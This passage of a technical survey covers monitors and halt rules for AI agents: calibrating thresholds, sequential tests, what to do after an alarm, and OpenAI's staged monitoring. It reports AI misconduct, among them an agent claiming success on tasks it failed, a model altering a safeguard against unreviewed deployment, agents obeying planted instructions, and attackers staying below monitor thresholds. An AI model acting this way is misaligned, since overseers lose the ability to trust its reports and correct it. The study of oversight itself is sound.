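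As an extreme case, suppose 8% of good designs score above every bad design and the other 92% score below every bad design. The AUROC is high, at 0.92, but any threshold that stops only 5% of good designs lies above all the bad ones and catches none of them. Now suppose a different signal scores half the bad designs above every good one and can't distinguish the other half from good designs. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it can catch half the bad designs with no false alarms.

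Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, found a real monitor with almost the same problem as the first invented one. The audit covers probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Gao also built monitors that read only the visible text and monitors that combined the two. Before testing, Gao fixed thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence. The combined monitors gave these results:

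| Test | What the monitor predicts | Good calibration cases | AUROC | Detection at 5% setting | Detection at 10% setting | False alarms at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
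| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

In AgentDojo, an agent reads data in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. Gao ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, up to ten times on each case. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe attempt. Of the 82 cases, 75 had a safe attempt, 38 had an unsafe one and 31 had both.

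A probe that averaged the activations over the agent's whole input ranked single attempts best, with an AUROC of 0.92. It detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5% setting and four at its 10% setting. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so its thresholds were too high to be useful. The thresholds had to allow for ten chances of a false alarm per case, whereas the AUROC compared attempts one at a time.

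The other AgentDojo monitors erred in the opposite direction, raising false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases (19% to 20%) at the 10% setting. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The few detections at the 5% setting all came from one part of the test, in which the agent used the messaging program Slack.

On ST-WebAgentBench, calibration failed before testing began, because 23 good cases are too few to set a threshold even for a 10% budget. The test set contained 2,237 scored actions, but these came from only a few dozen task templates, and actions from the same template aren't independent. Without a threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as having no threshold rather than as a false-alarm rate of 0%, which would look like a success.

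Probes did help in Models Under Pressure, where adding activations to the text raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%. But no monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao had required at both settings. The AgentDojo result also covers only one small model and one kind of attack, and its 38 unsafe cases were two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. The result depends heavily on the use of ten attempts per case. With one attempt, the text-only monitor detected 36% of the unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 5% over ten attempts, though the single-attempt test had only 14 unsafe cases.

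Developers who choose monitors by AUROC may therefore pick the wrong one. In a further experiment on LASR, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where false alarms are few. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 9% to 7%. A similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered detection from 72% to 57%. Overseers should ask for the detection rate at the false-alarm rate they can accept, measured on the unit they will stop.

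### Why misses are harder to measure

Measuring a rule's false-alarm rate requires good designs, which are plentiful. The same minimum number of bad designs is needed to measure its miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that a rule misses at most 5% of bad designs, the overseers need at least 59 independent bad designs, and the rule must catch all of them. If one design in 1,000 is bad, they would have to label about 59,000 designs to find that many. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% takes 299 bad designs, which would mean labelling about 299,000.

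Error rates estimated from small samples are very uncertain. Claude Code's auto mode has an estimated miss rate of 17%, but sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The estimate may also be too low, because people can't label harms they didn't notice, and monitors probably miss those harms too.

Schirmer and colleagues can also calibrate a threshold to limit misses. They apply the same formula to bad cases and choose the loosest threshold that satisfies it. On mathematics problems, this kept misses within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. They know of no other language-model monitor that guarantees a limit on misses, although Sadhuka and colleagues point out that their own test would do so if the roles of good and bad were swapped. Both approaches need many bad cases, which are easy to collect when they are wrong answers to mathematics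 problems but not when they are attempts to sabotage a company's computers.

Overseers can create bad cases by planting instructions, as AgentDojo does, or by paying people to attack the system. The guarantee then covers only attacks like those. If real attacks are more subtle, the miss rate will be higher, and overseers won't be able to tell from the calibration.

### Accumulating evidence over time

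A rule that compares each step with a fixed threshold ignores any evidence that falls below it. Ten mildly suspicious steps may together be stronger evidence than one very suspicious step, and a sequential test adds up the evidence across steps.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard version in the 1940s. After each check, the overseers multiply together the likelihood ratios so far. For a false-alarm rate f and a detection rate d, they halt the agent when the product reaches about d/f and clear it when the product falls to about (1 − d)/(1 − f). With f = 5% and d = 90%, they halt at 18 and clear at 0.105. Suppose bad agents ask for extra permissions at 30% of steps and good agents at 10%. Each request multiplies the product by 3, and each step without one multiplies it by about 0.78. If an agent makes requests at its first three steps, the product reaches 27 and the overseers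 halt it. If it makes none in its first nine steps, the product falls to 0.104 and they clear it.

Clearing an agent is risky if it could turn bad later, for example by reading a planted instruction at step 500. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, never clears anything. It keeps a running total W of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

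Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log LR(sₙ)).

It raises an alarm when W reaches a limit. Because of the reset, an agent can't use a long stretch of good behaviour to offset bad behaviour later.

A survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrates the tradeoff with a signal whose average rises at step 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small a change to see by eye. CUSUM with a limit of 2 detects the change 60 steps later. Lowering the limit to 1 would make it react faster, but it then raises a false alarm at step 112.

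For tests of this kind, statisticians measure false alarms by the average run length, the average number of checks before a good design triggers one. If the average run length is A, and each check after the change adds D to the total on average, then for large A no test can have a worst-case average delay much below

log A / D,

and CUSUM comes close to that limit. If the signal shifts by one standard deviation, D is 0.5. An average run length of 100 then implies a delay of about 9 checks, and one of 10,000 implies about 18. Overseers can therefore make false alarms 100 times rarer by waiting twice as long.

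Whether it is safe to wait for a test to accumulate evidence depends on how quickly the harm happens. A slow data leak leaves time for this, but an agent can delete a database in one step. Xie and colleagues note that a test on each observation alone, known as a Shewhart chart, has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. A monitor for an agent with dangerous permissions therefore needs a threshold for each single step as well as one for the running total.

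Itkin compared the detection delay of real monitors with the theoretical minimum, using models that begin to make things up partway through a text. At an average run length of 100 tokens, the minimum was about 1.3 tokens. In the cases they caught, a trained recurrent network took 11 to 13 tokens and a simple linear classifier took 31. All the monitors missed more than two thirds of the cases, and including those raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Most of the network's advantage came from a better score at each token, not from accumulating scores.

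#### E-values and guarantees for a whole run

An average run length can hide early false alarms. A monitor that stops half of good agents at the first step and the rest at step 1,999 has an average run length of 1,000 steps, but nobody would want to use it.

Overseers can instead limit the chance that a good run ever triggers an alarm. They can do this with an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the design is good. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the design is bad, at odds that would be fair if it were good. If the design is good, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A monitor that halts the system when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for the whole run, however many checks it makes.

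Sadhuka and colleagues built a monitor for agents on this principle. At each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. Because that ratio is an estimate, a limit of 1/α no longer guarantees that false alarms stay within the budget, so they set the limit from calibration runs.

They also explain why accurate probabilities don't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor gives some runs a 30% chance of success and 30% of them succeed, its scores are accurate. But if those runs include all of the agent's successes, stopping them produces a false-alarm rate of 100%. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs. Stopping runs when the raw score fell below 40% caught 84% of failures but also stopped 60% of successes. Their own method caught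 78% of failures and stopped 31% of successes. A calibrated threshold on the raw score caught only 36% of failures and stopped 12% of successes.

Schirmer and colleagues found much less benefit. On mathematics, the e-value method caught about as many wrong solutions as a calibrated threshold, or somewhat more, but caught them later. The version with a limit of 1/α also exceeded its budget on Mistral at the 5% and 10% settings. The scores may explain the difference. On HotpotQA, a language model wrote its probability as text, and such answers tend to bunch at round numbers, which leaves few usable thresholds. That would explain why the calibrated threshold used only 12 points of its 40-point budget. With finer scores, a single calibrated threshold is a sensible place to start.

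For monitors that run indefinitely, *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) adds up e-values that start at successive steps. This guarantees an average run length even if the overseers don't know how the scores of good or bad designs are distributed. The paper applies the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers' results, assuming little more than that no game's margin would exceed 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the test detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

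Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that these tests also limit the chance of an early false alarm. If the guaranteed average run length before a false alarm is b checks, the chance of a false alarm within the first t checks is at most t/b. With b = 1,000, the chance is at most 10% over the first 100 checks.

Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple anomaly detector that caught every failed run on three agent benchmarks while stopping fewer than 10% of successful runs. On average, its alarms came with 4% to 8% of the run left. Their own monitor caught fewer failures on some benchmarks, but its alarms typically came with 15% to 39% of the run left.

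### When deployment differs from calibration

All these guarantees assume that good designs in use resemble those in the calibration set. New kinds of task, longer runs or an updated model can break that assumption by changing the scores of good designs.

The AgentDojo monitors raised twice as many false alarms as planned. Huang and colleagues found a smaller gap between planned and actual rates. With a limit of 10%, their monitor's false-alarm rate averaged about 7% to 9% on a web-browsing benchmark and 11% to 13% on τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. Their guarantee holds only on average, so one unlucky calibration set could produce an excess of that size. CURA's threshold failed to transfer, and RESCUE's actual false-alarm rate differed from the intended one.

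Overseers can detect this kind of drift if someone reviews the designs that the rule stops. They can count the false alarms, compare them with the budget and recalibrate on recent good cases. If they also use the calibration cases to choose between several signals, they need fresh cases to set the threshold, since the chosen signal may have performed best on the old ones partly by luck.

An attacker who learns to stay below the threshold changes only the scores of bad designs, so the false-alarm rate stays at its target while the detection rate falls sharply. To notice the drop, overseers have to review a large random sample of the designs that passed. If one design in 1,000 is bad and the rule misses 10% of the bad ones, 10,000 passed designs will contain about one bad design.

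## What happens after the alarm: stop, reset, pause or hand over

How strict a halt rule should be depends on what happens after the alarm, as well as on error rates. Overseers can end a run for good, reset the system and start again, pause it for a check, or hand the task to a person or a stronger model. Mistakenly ending a good agent's run may waste a day, compared with a minute for a pause. The response also determines how much harm an alarm prevents when the agent is bad, so the same monitor can be too strict with one response and too lenient with another.

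### Which failures a response can rescue

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared carrying on with following a fixed recovery script, using simulated robot arms. The researchers ran two robot-control models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on object-handling tasks, and 262 of the 1,562 runs failed. They saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every 8 or 10 steps, then ran 128,340 replays from 10,083 of these states. In some replays the robot carried on with the task, and in others it first froze, let go of anything it was trying to grip and pulled back its arm. Replaying from the same state let the researchers compare what each response would have achieved, which they couldn't have done from an ordinary log because it records only the response that was chosen.

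The researchers counted a failed run as recoverable if, at some saved state, the robot still had an estimated chance of at least 50% of finishing in time. On a harder set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs. It could have recovered in 14 of the 66 by carrying on and in 33 with the script. In 32, neither response could have rescued the run. But the script did worse than carrying on in other tests, where the researchers weakened the model by adding noise to its movements. Of 51 failures, 50 were recoverable by carrying on and 43 with the script. With more noise, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by carrying on and 41 with the script.

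In recoverable runs, the chance to recover also ended early, typically at step 44 of the 220 allowed, or at step 64 with the script. One of the monitors tested raises an alarm when the arm has stopped moving for too long. It caught failures at step 133 on average, which is early enough to save some time but usually too late to recover.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

A halt rule is worth having if it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss that the rule prevents when it stops a bad design. For each design submitted, a rule with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f prevents an average loss of bdM, where b is the base rate, and causes an average loss of (1 − b)fF. Setting the two equal gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

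f* = b/(1 − b) × d × M/F.

Overseers would do better to switch the rule off if its false-alarm rate is above f*. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive a version of this formula for stopping a robot, resetting it and trying again. They measure every penalty in resets and assume that a typical successful run of 97 steps counts as a tenth of a reset, so each step counts as 0.1/97.

Someone has to reset the robot after a failed run anyway, so an alarm saves only the time that the run would have gone on wasting. The monitor for stalled arms caught failures at step 133 on average, and they would otherwise have lasted until step 220:

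M = (0.1/97) × (220 − 133) = 0.090.

A false alarm costs a reset and a fresh start. Completing a task from a fresh start costs 0.297 on average, including any failures along the way. Against this, the overseers save the time that the stopped run still needed. False alarms came at step 61.9 on average, in runs that would have finished at step 116:

F = 1 + 0.297 − (0.1/97) × (116 − 61.9) = 1.241.

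OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.72% of runs and the monitor caught 87.9% of these failures, so

f* = (0.1372/0.8628) × 0.879 × 0.090/1.241 = 1.01%.

The researchers set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms added 0.0835 resets per completed task. The result was similar for π0.5, where the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

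Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised few false alarms. It would save all 220 steps, which are worth 0.227 resets. With F unchanged, it would break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.227/1.241, or 2.9%. The researchers put this ceiling at 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms come and which runs they stop. The ceiling is low because each false alarm wastes more than five times as much as an early stop can save, and because about six runs succeed for every one that fails. By the cost-based threshold derived earlier, overseers using the monitor for stalled arms should stop a run only if its chance of failing is at least about 93%.

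#### Why the real monitors didn't help

The researchers tested four kinds of monitor on the two models, and none clearly beat never intervening. Each had a different weakness. The monitor for stalled arms raised its alarms late. Another, which read OpenVLA-OFT's internal activations, ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5%, which added about half a reset per completed task. A third, which compared several actions sampled from π0.5, had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%. Even an otherwise perfect monitor could have a rate of only about that much without doing worse than never intervening. This monitor had other errors too, and its estimated overall result was slightly worse than that of never intervening.

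Standard measures of accuracy and timing did not reveal this. They favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, while the cost comparison with never intervening favoured them in none of 15. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs, which suggests that not intervening cost the least. Sending the robot into the recovery script instead of resetting it cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear gain.

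A monitor sometimes helped when failures were common. On a weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT that failed in 34% of runs, the monitor that read internal activations saved 0.043 resets per completed task. At that base rate, the odds of failure, b/(1 − b), are 0.52 instead of 0.16, so there are about three times as many failures to catch for each false alarm. But the same monitor beat never intervening in only three of six tests on weakened models.

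All the failures in this study were runs that reached the time limit in a simulator, so a miss only wasted time. Even a little damage per failure would change the conclusion. Suppose each failure also did damage worth 0.6 resets, and an alarm always came in time to prevent it. The break-even rate for the monitor of stalled arms would then rise from 1% to about 7.25%, which is its actual rate. For a system that could cause serious harm, the damage per failure is far larger than 0.6 resets, and the argument against stopping no longer holds.

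A gentler response has a similar effect. Suppose each alarm paused the robot for a reliable check equivalent to 0.05 resets, and only the failing runs were then reset. F would fall from 1.241 to 0.05, and M would fall from 0.090 to 0.040 because the 0.05 is subtracted there too. The break-even rate would be about 11%, so the same monitor, with the same false alarms, would be worth using.

### Stopping, handing over and restarting software agents

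Studies of software agents show the same dependence on the response. In *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the response is to give up on a programming task. Liang and colleagues show that giving up lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of computing costs it saves is greater than the cost of monitoring, as a share of the same total, plus the share of good runs it stops.

Their small monitor met this condition on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The monitor stopped 1% of the good runs and 5% of the bad ones, and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 20% of the bad runs, but its monitoring cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 cost of running every task to the end.

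On a second set of problems, the small monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 24%, but it stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, far above the target of 5%. The agent spent about 55% as much as it did without the monitor and solved 72% as many problems. That trade-off suits someone who has plenty of interchangeable tasks and can spend the savings on more of them, but not someone who needs those particular problems solved.

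#### Handing the task to a stronger model

Stopping a run can save money, but it can't turn a failure into a success, so every false alarm lowers the number of tasks solved. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a desktop computer and fully solved 290 of 361 tasks, or 80.3%. The agent ended 64 of its 71 failures by claiming success, so its own reports couldn't replace a monitor. The monitor tracked signs such as repeated actions and phrases like "going in circles". With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, ending the run at each alarm reduced the text the agent generated by 28% but lowered the share of solved tasks to 72.3%.

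Kumar and colleagues avoided this loss by having each alarm call in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which read the task, the plan and the agent's recent steps, then gave a short correction or ordered a new plan. They used a stricter threshold for this, which flagged 46 of the 290 good runs. When they reran those 46 tasks with the stronger model on call, 38 still succeeded. The stronger model also rescued 23 failures, so the total was 290 − 8 + 23 = 305 tasks, or 84.5%. If each of the 46 false alarms had ended the run, the agent would have solved only 244 tasks, or 68%, so the threshold worked well for handing over even though it was too strict for stopping.

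Some of the 23 rescues may be due more to a second attempt than to the alarm. The researchers reran the failed tasks and did not compare the monitor with calling in the stronger model at random moments. Having Claude Opus 5 write the plan for every failed task from the start also rescued 23 tasks, but it used the stronger model on all of them instead of about half.

#### Restarting with or without the earlier work

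Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, chose different false-alarm budgets for different responses. For stopping alone they recommend 5%, which on one coding model, Qwen3.6-27B, saved 20% of the tokens. For restarting they used 10% and 25%, because a restart can rescue a bad run and may still complete a good one. They compared a restart from scratch with one that offered the new attempt the code edits from the old one, which it could inspect, apply or ignore. For 1,000 runs at the 25% setting, their rates work out roughly as follows:

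| Response to the alarms | Good runs lost | Bad runs rescued | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 0 | 666 |
| Restart from scratch | 44 | 46 | 668 |
| Restart with the earlier edits available | 14 | 66 | 718 |

The monitor stopped about 160 good runs and 228 bad ones, whether the agent then restarted from scratch or kept its edits. Restarting from scratch lost nearly as many tasks as it gained. Keeping the edits made false alarms less harmful, because a good run that had nearly finished could resume with most of its work intact. However, it used 44% more computation than running the agent without a monitor, compared with 18% more for restarting from scratch.

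Restarting looks worse still when the old and new attempts share one budget. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents, replacing restarted runs with other recorded attempts at the same task. Continuing the first attempt solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and threshold. In the largest collection, with a 75,000-token limit, continuing solved 46.2% of tasks, compared with 41.5% when the half of the runs that looked worst at 20,000 tokens were restarted.

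The monitors could tell hard tasks from easy ones to some extent, but after 20,000 tokens they couldn't tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task (AUROC 0.50, no better than chance). A monitor like this restarts the agent on tasks it will probably fail again.

### Accurate predictors that make results worse

Some responses try to correct an agent without ending its run. They can fail even when the monitor is accurate. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a small critic model that had an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On questions that require several facts, undoing actions cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Another, GLM-4.7, did about as well with the interventions as without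 them, or slightly worse.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that it ruins. With a base rate b of failing runs, the success rate changes by

b × recovery rate − (1 − b) × disruption rate,

so intervening helps only if

b > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate).

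The researchers estimated these rates for a small model, Qwen-3-8B, in a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The intervention rescued 12% of failing runs and ruined 56% of successful ones, so it could help only if more than 82% of runs would fail without it. In the pilot 89% did, which implies a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The researchers recommend a pilot of at least 50 tasks before switching on such a system.

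Even a critic that intervened only in runs that were certain to fail would have raised success rates on the multi-fact questions by only 4 to 8 points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. For Qwen-3-8B, forbidding interventions until after step 5 gave a success rate of 53%, close to the critic's 54% at its best threshold. With no intervention, the success rate was 57%.

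A message that orders an agent to stop can be just as indiscriminate. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) reports that the web-page text that halted the largest share of malicious agents, 53%, also cut harmless agents' task completion rate from 79% to under 1%.

### Matching the response to the case

As with the option to investigate, overseers can set a low threshold for a mild response, such as a pause for a check, and a higher one for stopping the system outright. OpenAI's pauses for its Astra agents are a mild first response.

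A ladder like this assumes that the more likely a design is to be bad, the more severe the response should be. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, found that this can be false. They returned ALFWorld agents to the same point in a task and tried three actions: continuing, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. Among cases with a predicted chance of failure above 70%, handing over was best in 46%, because the expert could still finish the task. Quitting was best in 48%, because it was already too late and handing over only used more resources. The two kinds of case were mixed together at every level of predicted failure, so no threshold could separate them.

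Zhang and colleagues improved decisions by training the monitor to predict how well a handover would turn out instead of whether the agent would fail. This cut the average loss compared with the best possible choice from 0.51 to 0.09. Making the predicted probabilities more accurate didn't help. One correction reduced the average error in a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged, because it kept the cases in the same order.

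They then tested the approach on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called. A controller trained on the outcomes of handovers called it in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. A controller that called it when it predicted failure did so in 48% of tasks and succeeded in 37%. Handing over every task led to success in 40%. The advantage of training on outcomes was much smaller on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where the only help was having the same model check its own answer. The method also requires overseers to replay the same situation with different responses, which is easy in a simulator but much harder in a live system.

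*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) matches three responses to three causes of failure in programming agents. If the problem is too hard for most models, the agent should stop or ask a human. If the model is weak, a stronger one should take over. If the model can solve the problem but this attempt has gone wrong, it should try again. In a set of repeated runs by two older models, differences between attempts accounted for 42% of the variation in results, so there is a lot that retries could fix.

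Current monitors don't identify the attempts that a retry would fix. Shi and Assunção built a score that predicted failure using only how often other models had failed the same problem. Its AUROC was 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for monitors that read the agent's run. Once the problem's difficulty and the model were known, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions. An alarm from such a monitor may correctly predict failure without helping overseers decide whether to retry, hand over or give up.

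### When stopping is not the safe state

A halt rule needs to put the system in a safe state. For a program that writes text, stopping is usually enough. But stopping a program halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, and a vehicle in traffic can do harm by braking, moving or standing still, as three incidents with self-driving cars show.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to then wait one second before acting, because false alarms had raised concerns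 about needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to confirm the hazard, or the safety driver time to take over. The driver wasn't watching the road, and the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

Uber's concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. But the company had reduced false alarms by delaying the response to every alarm, including the true ones, and it relied on a human to react within a second. It later removed the delay.

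Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had the opposite problem in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall notice to the US road-safety regulator, the software had mistaken the crash for a collision from the side, after which pulling over would often be sensible. With someone under the car, the safe response was to stay still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, detecting that something had gone wrong wasn't enough to choose the right response.

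In December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked traffic in San Francisco by stopping at junctions after a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo suspended its service. It said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited too long in the road.

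Asking a person for confirmation causes little delay when there is one alarm, but the delay can grow quickly when many alarms arrive together. Suppose a remote team can answer 40 requests a minute from cars and normally receives 10. If an outage raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a newly stopped car has to wait 15 minutes for an answer. Overseers can't predict this from a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary days, because they would have to assume that alarms are independent. If they plan to hand cases to people, they need to know how many alarms a single cause could trigger at once and what the system should do if nobody answers. Claude Code's auto mode ends the process when there is no user to ask, which is usually safe for a programming agent, but stopping this way could leave a car in the middle of a junction.

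## Automatic stops in deployed AI systems

Companies that monitor widely used AI models have the same problem as Waymo's remote staff, because even a very accurate monitor can raise more alarms than people can check. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are bad, and its monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 0.1% of the good ones. Each day it flags 9 bad sessions and about 1,000 good ones, so only one flag in 112 is correct. If each flag takes 10 minutes to check, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days, and each of them will see a real problem less than once every two days on average.

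### Checking in stages

Companies can reduce this load by putting several automatic checks before the human review, each stronger than the last and run only on what the previous one flagged, as in the two stages of Claude Code's auto mode. The first check can be very strict, because its false alarms cost only a little more computation. With invented but plausible error rates, the million sessions might shrink like this:

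| Check | Good sessions still flagged | Bad sessions still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 999,990 | 10 |
| Cheap check: flags 5% of good sessions and 99% of bad ones | 50,000 | 9.9 |
| Stronger model: clears 99% of the good sessions it sees and 5% of the bad ones | 500 | 9.4 |
| Full investigation: clears 95% of the good sessions it sees and 5% of the bad ones | 25 | 8.9 |

Staff now have 34 cases a day instead of 1,009, and the system still catches about nine of the ten bad sessions. The amount of computation is also manageable. If the stronger model uses 50 times as much computation per session as the first check, and the investigation 1,000 times as much, the average session uses 1 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 4 times as much as the first check alone. Investigating every session would use 1,000 times as much as the first check.

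When checks run in sequence, later checks can't catch a bad session that the first check has passed. The later checks' error rates also have to be measured on sessions that earlier checks flagged, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own models

In August 2026 OpenAI described a staged monitor for its training runs, evaluations and internal use of its models. It works as follows:

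1. Small classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and escalate anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators, which use more computation at each stage, examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. The system issues an alert, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes of the monitoring first surfacing the activity.
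4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it gives the alert the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Unless those teams can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used in the model runs it covers, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. The company previously focused on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires the monitor for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

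The last step of OpenAI's rule stops the system when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real. This is reasonable when missing a real problem is much worse than a false alarm. If staff had to prove that the alarm was real before pausing anything, the system would keep running in ambiguous cases.

With the two 30-minute periods, a suspicious agent could run for an hour before anyone pauses it, which is too slow to prevent a deletion. Staff may also be tempted to clear a doubtful alarm in the last few minutes before the deadline, especially if a pause would interrupt an expensive training run.

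Much of the evidence comes from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and others have found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

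### The customer version

OpenAI also monitors Astra agents that customers use in ChatGPT, in its programming agent Codex and through its API. Here the monitoring software can pause or end a conversation without waiting for staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor checks the agent's chain of thought, its actions and the rest of the conversation for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission.

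The agent keeps working while the monitor checks its actions. This avoids delaying every action but lets some harm happen before the stop. If half the harm is typically done by then, the stop prevents only the other half, which halves the break-even false-alarm rate.

When users of ChatGPT or Codex let a paused agent continue, OpenAI keeps the monitor running and may pause the same chat again. On mobile devices, and for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the company may be unable to give a detailed explanation or let the chat resume.

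Developers generally can't resume an API conversation after the monitor stops it. OpenAI tells them to halt any further actions, keep their records, have someone check the work already done, and not retry automatically. An alert that reports a successful block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped running. Some API requests contain nothing that links them into one conversation, and for these the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the agent. The monitor doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, an older interface.

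A false alarm does more harm in the API than in Codex because a stopped API run can't resume. If a miss does equal harm in both, a rule that weighs false alarms against misses would therefore require stronger evidence before stopping a run in the API. Letting developers resume a stopped run after a review would be even better, because it would make false alarms less harmful without adding misses.

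### What OpenAI has published about errors

OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. This can affect defensive cybersecurity, long-running agents, and tasks with no obvious connection to security. The system card's description of the customer monitor gives no rate of mistaken stops.

The closest figure comes from a simulation in which OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff, had Astra produce a new final turn for each, and ran its monitor on the results. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A system that stopped Astra at level 3 or above would have mistakenly stopped it on at most 0.063% of these tasks, and probably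 fewer because some flags were correct. In one flagged case, Astra changed a safeguard that prevented staff from deploying unreviewed code.

Stopping at level 1 would interrupt about one task in seven, compared with one in 1,600 at level 3. Flags at level 1 or 2, which 13.62% of tasks received, were often for something minor, such as overstating success.

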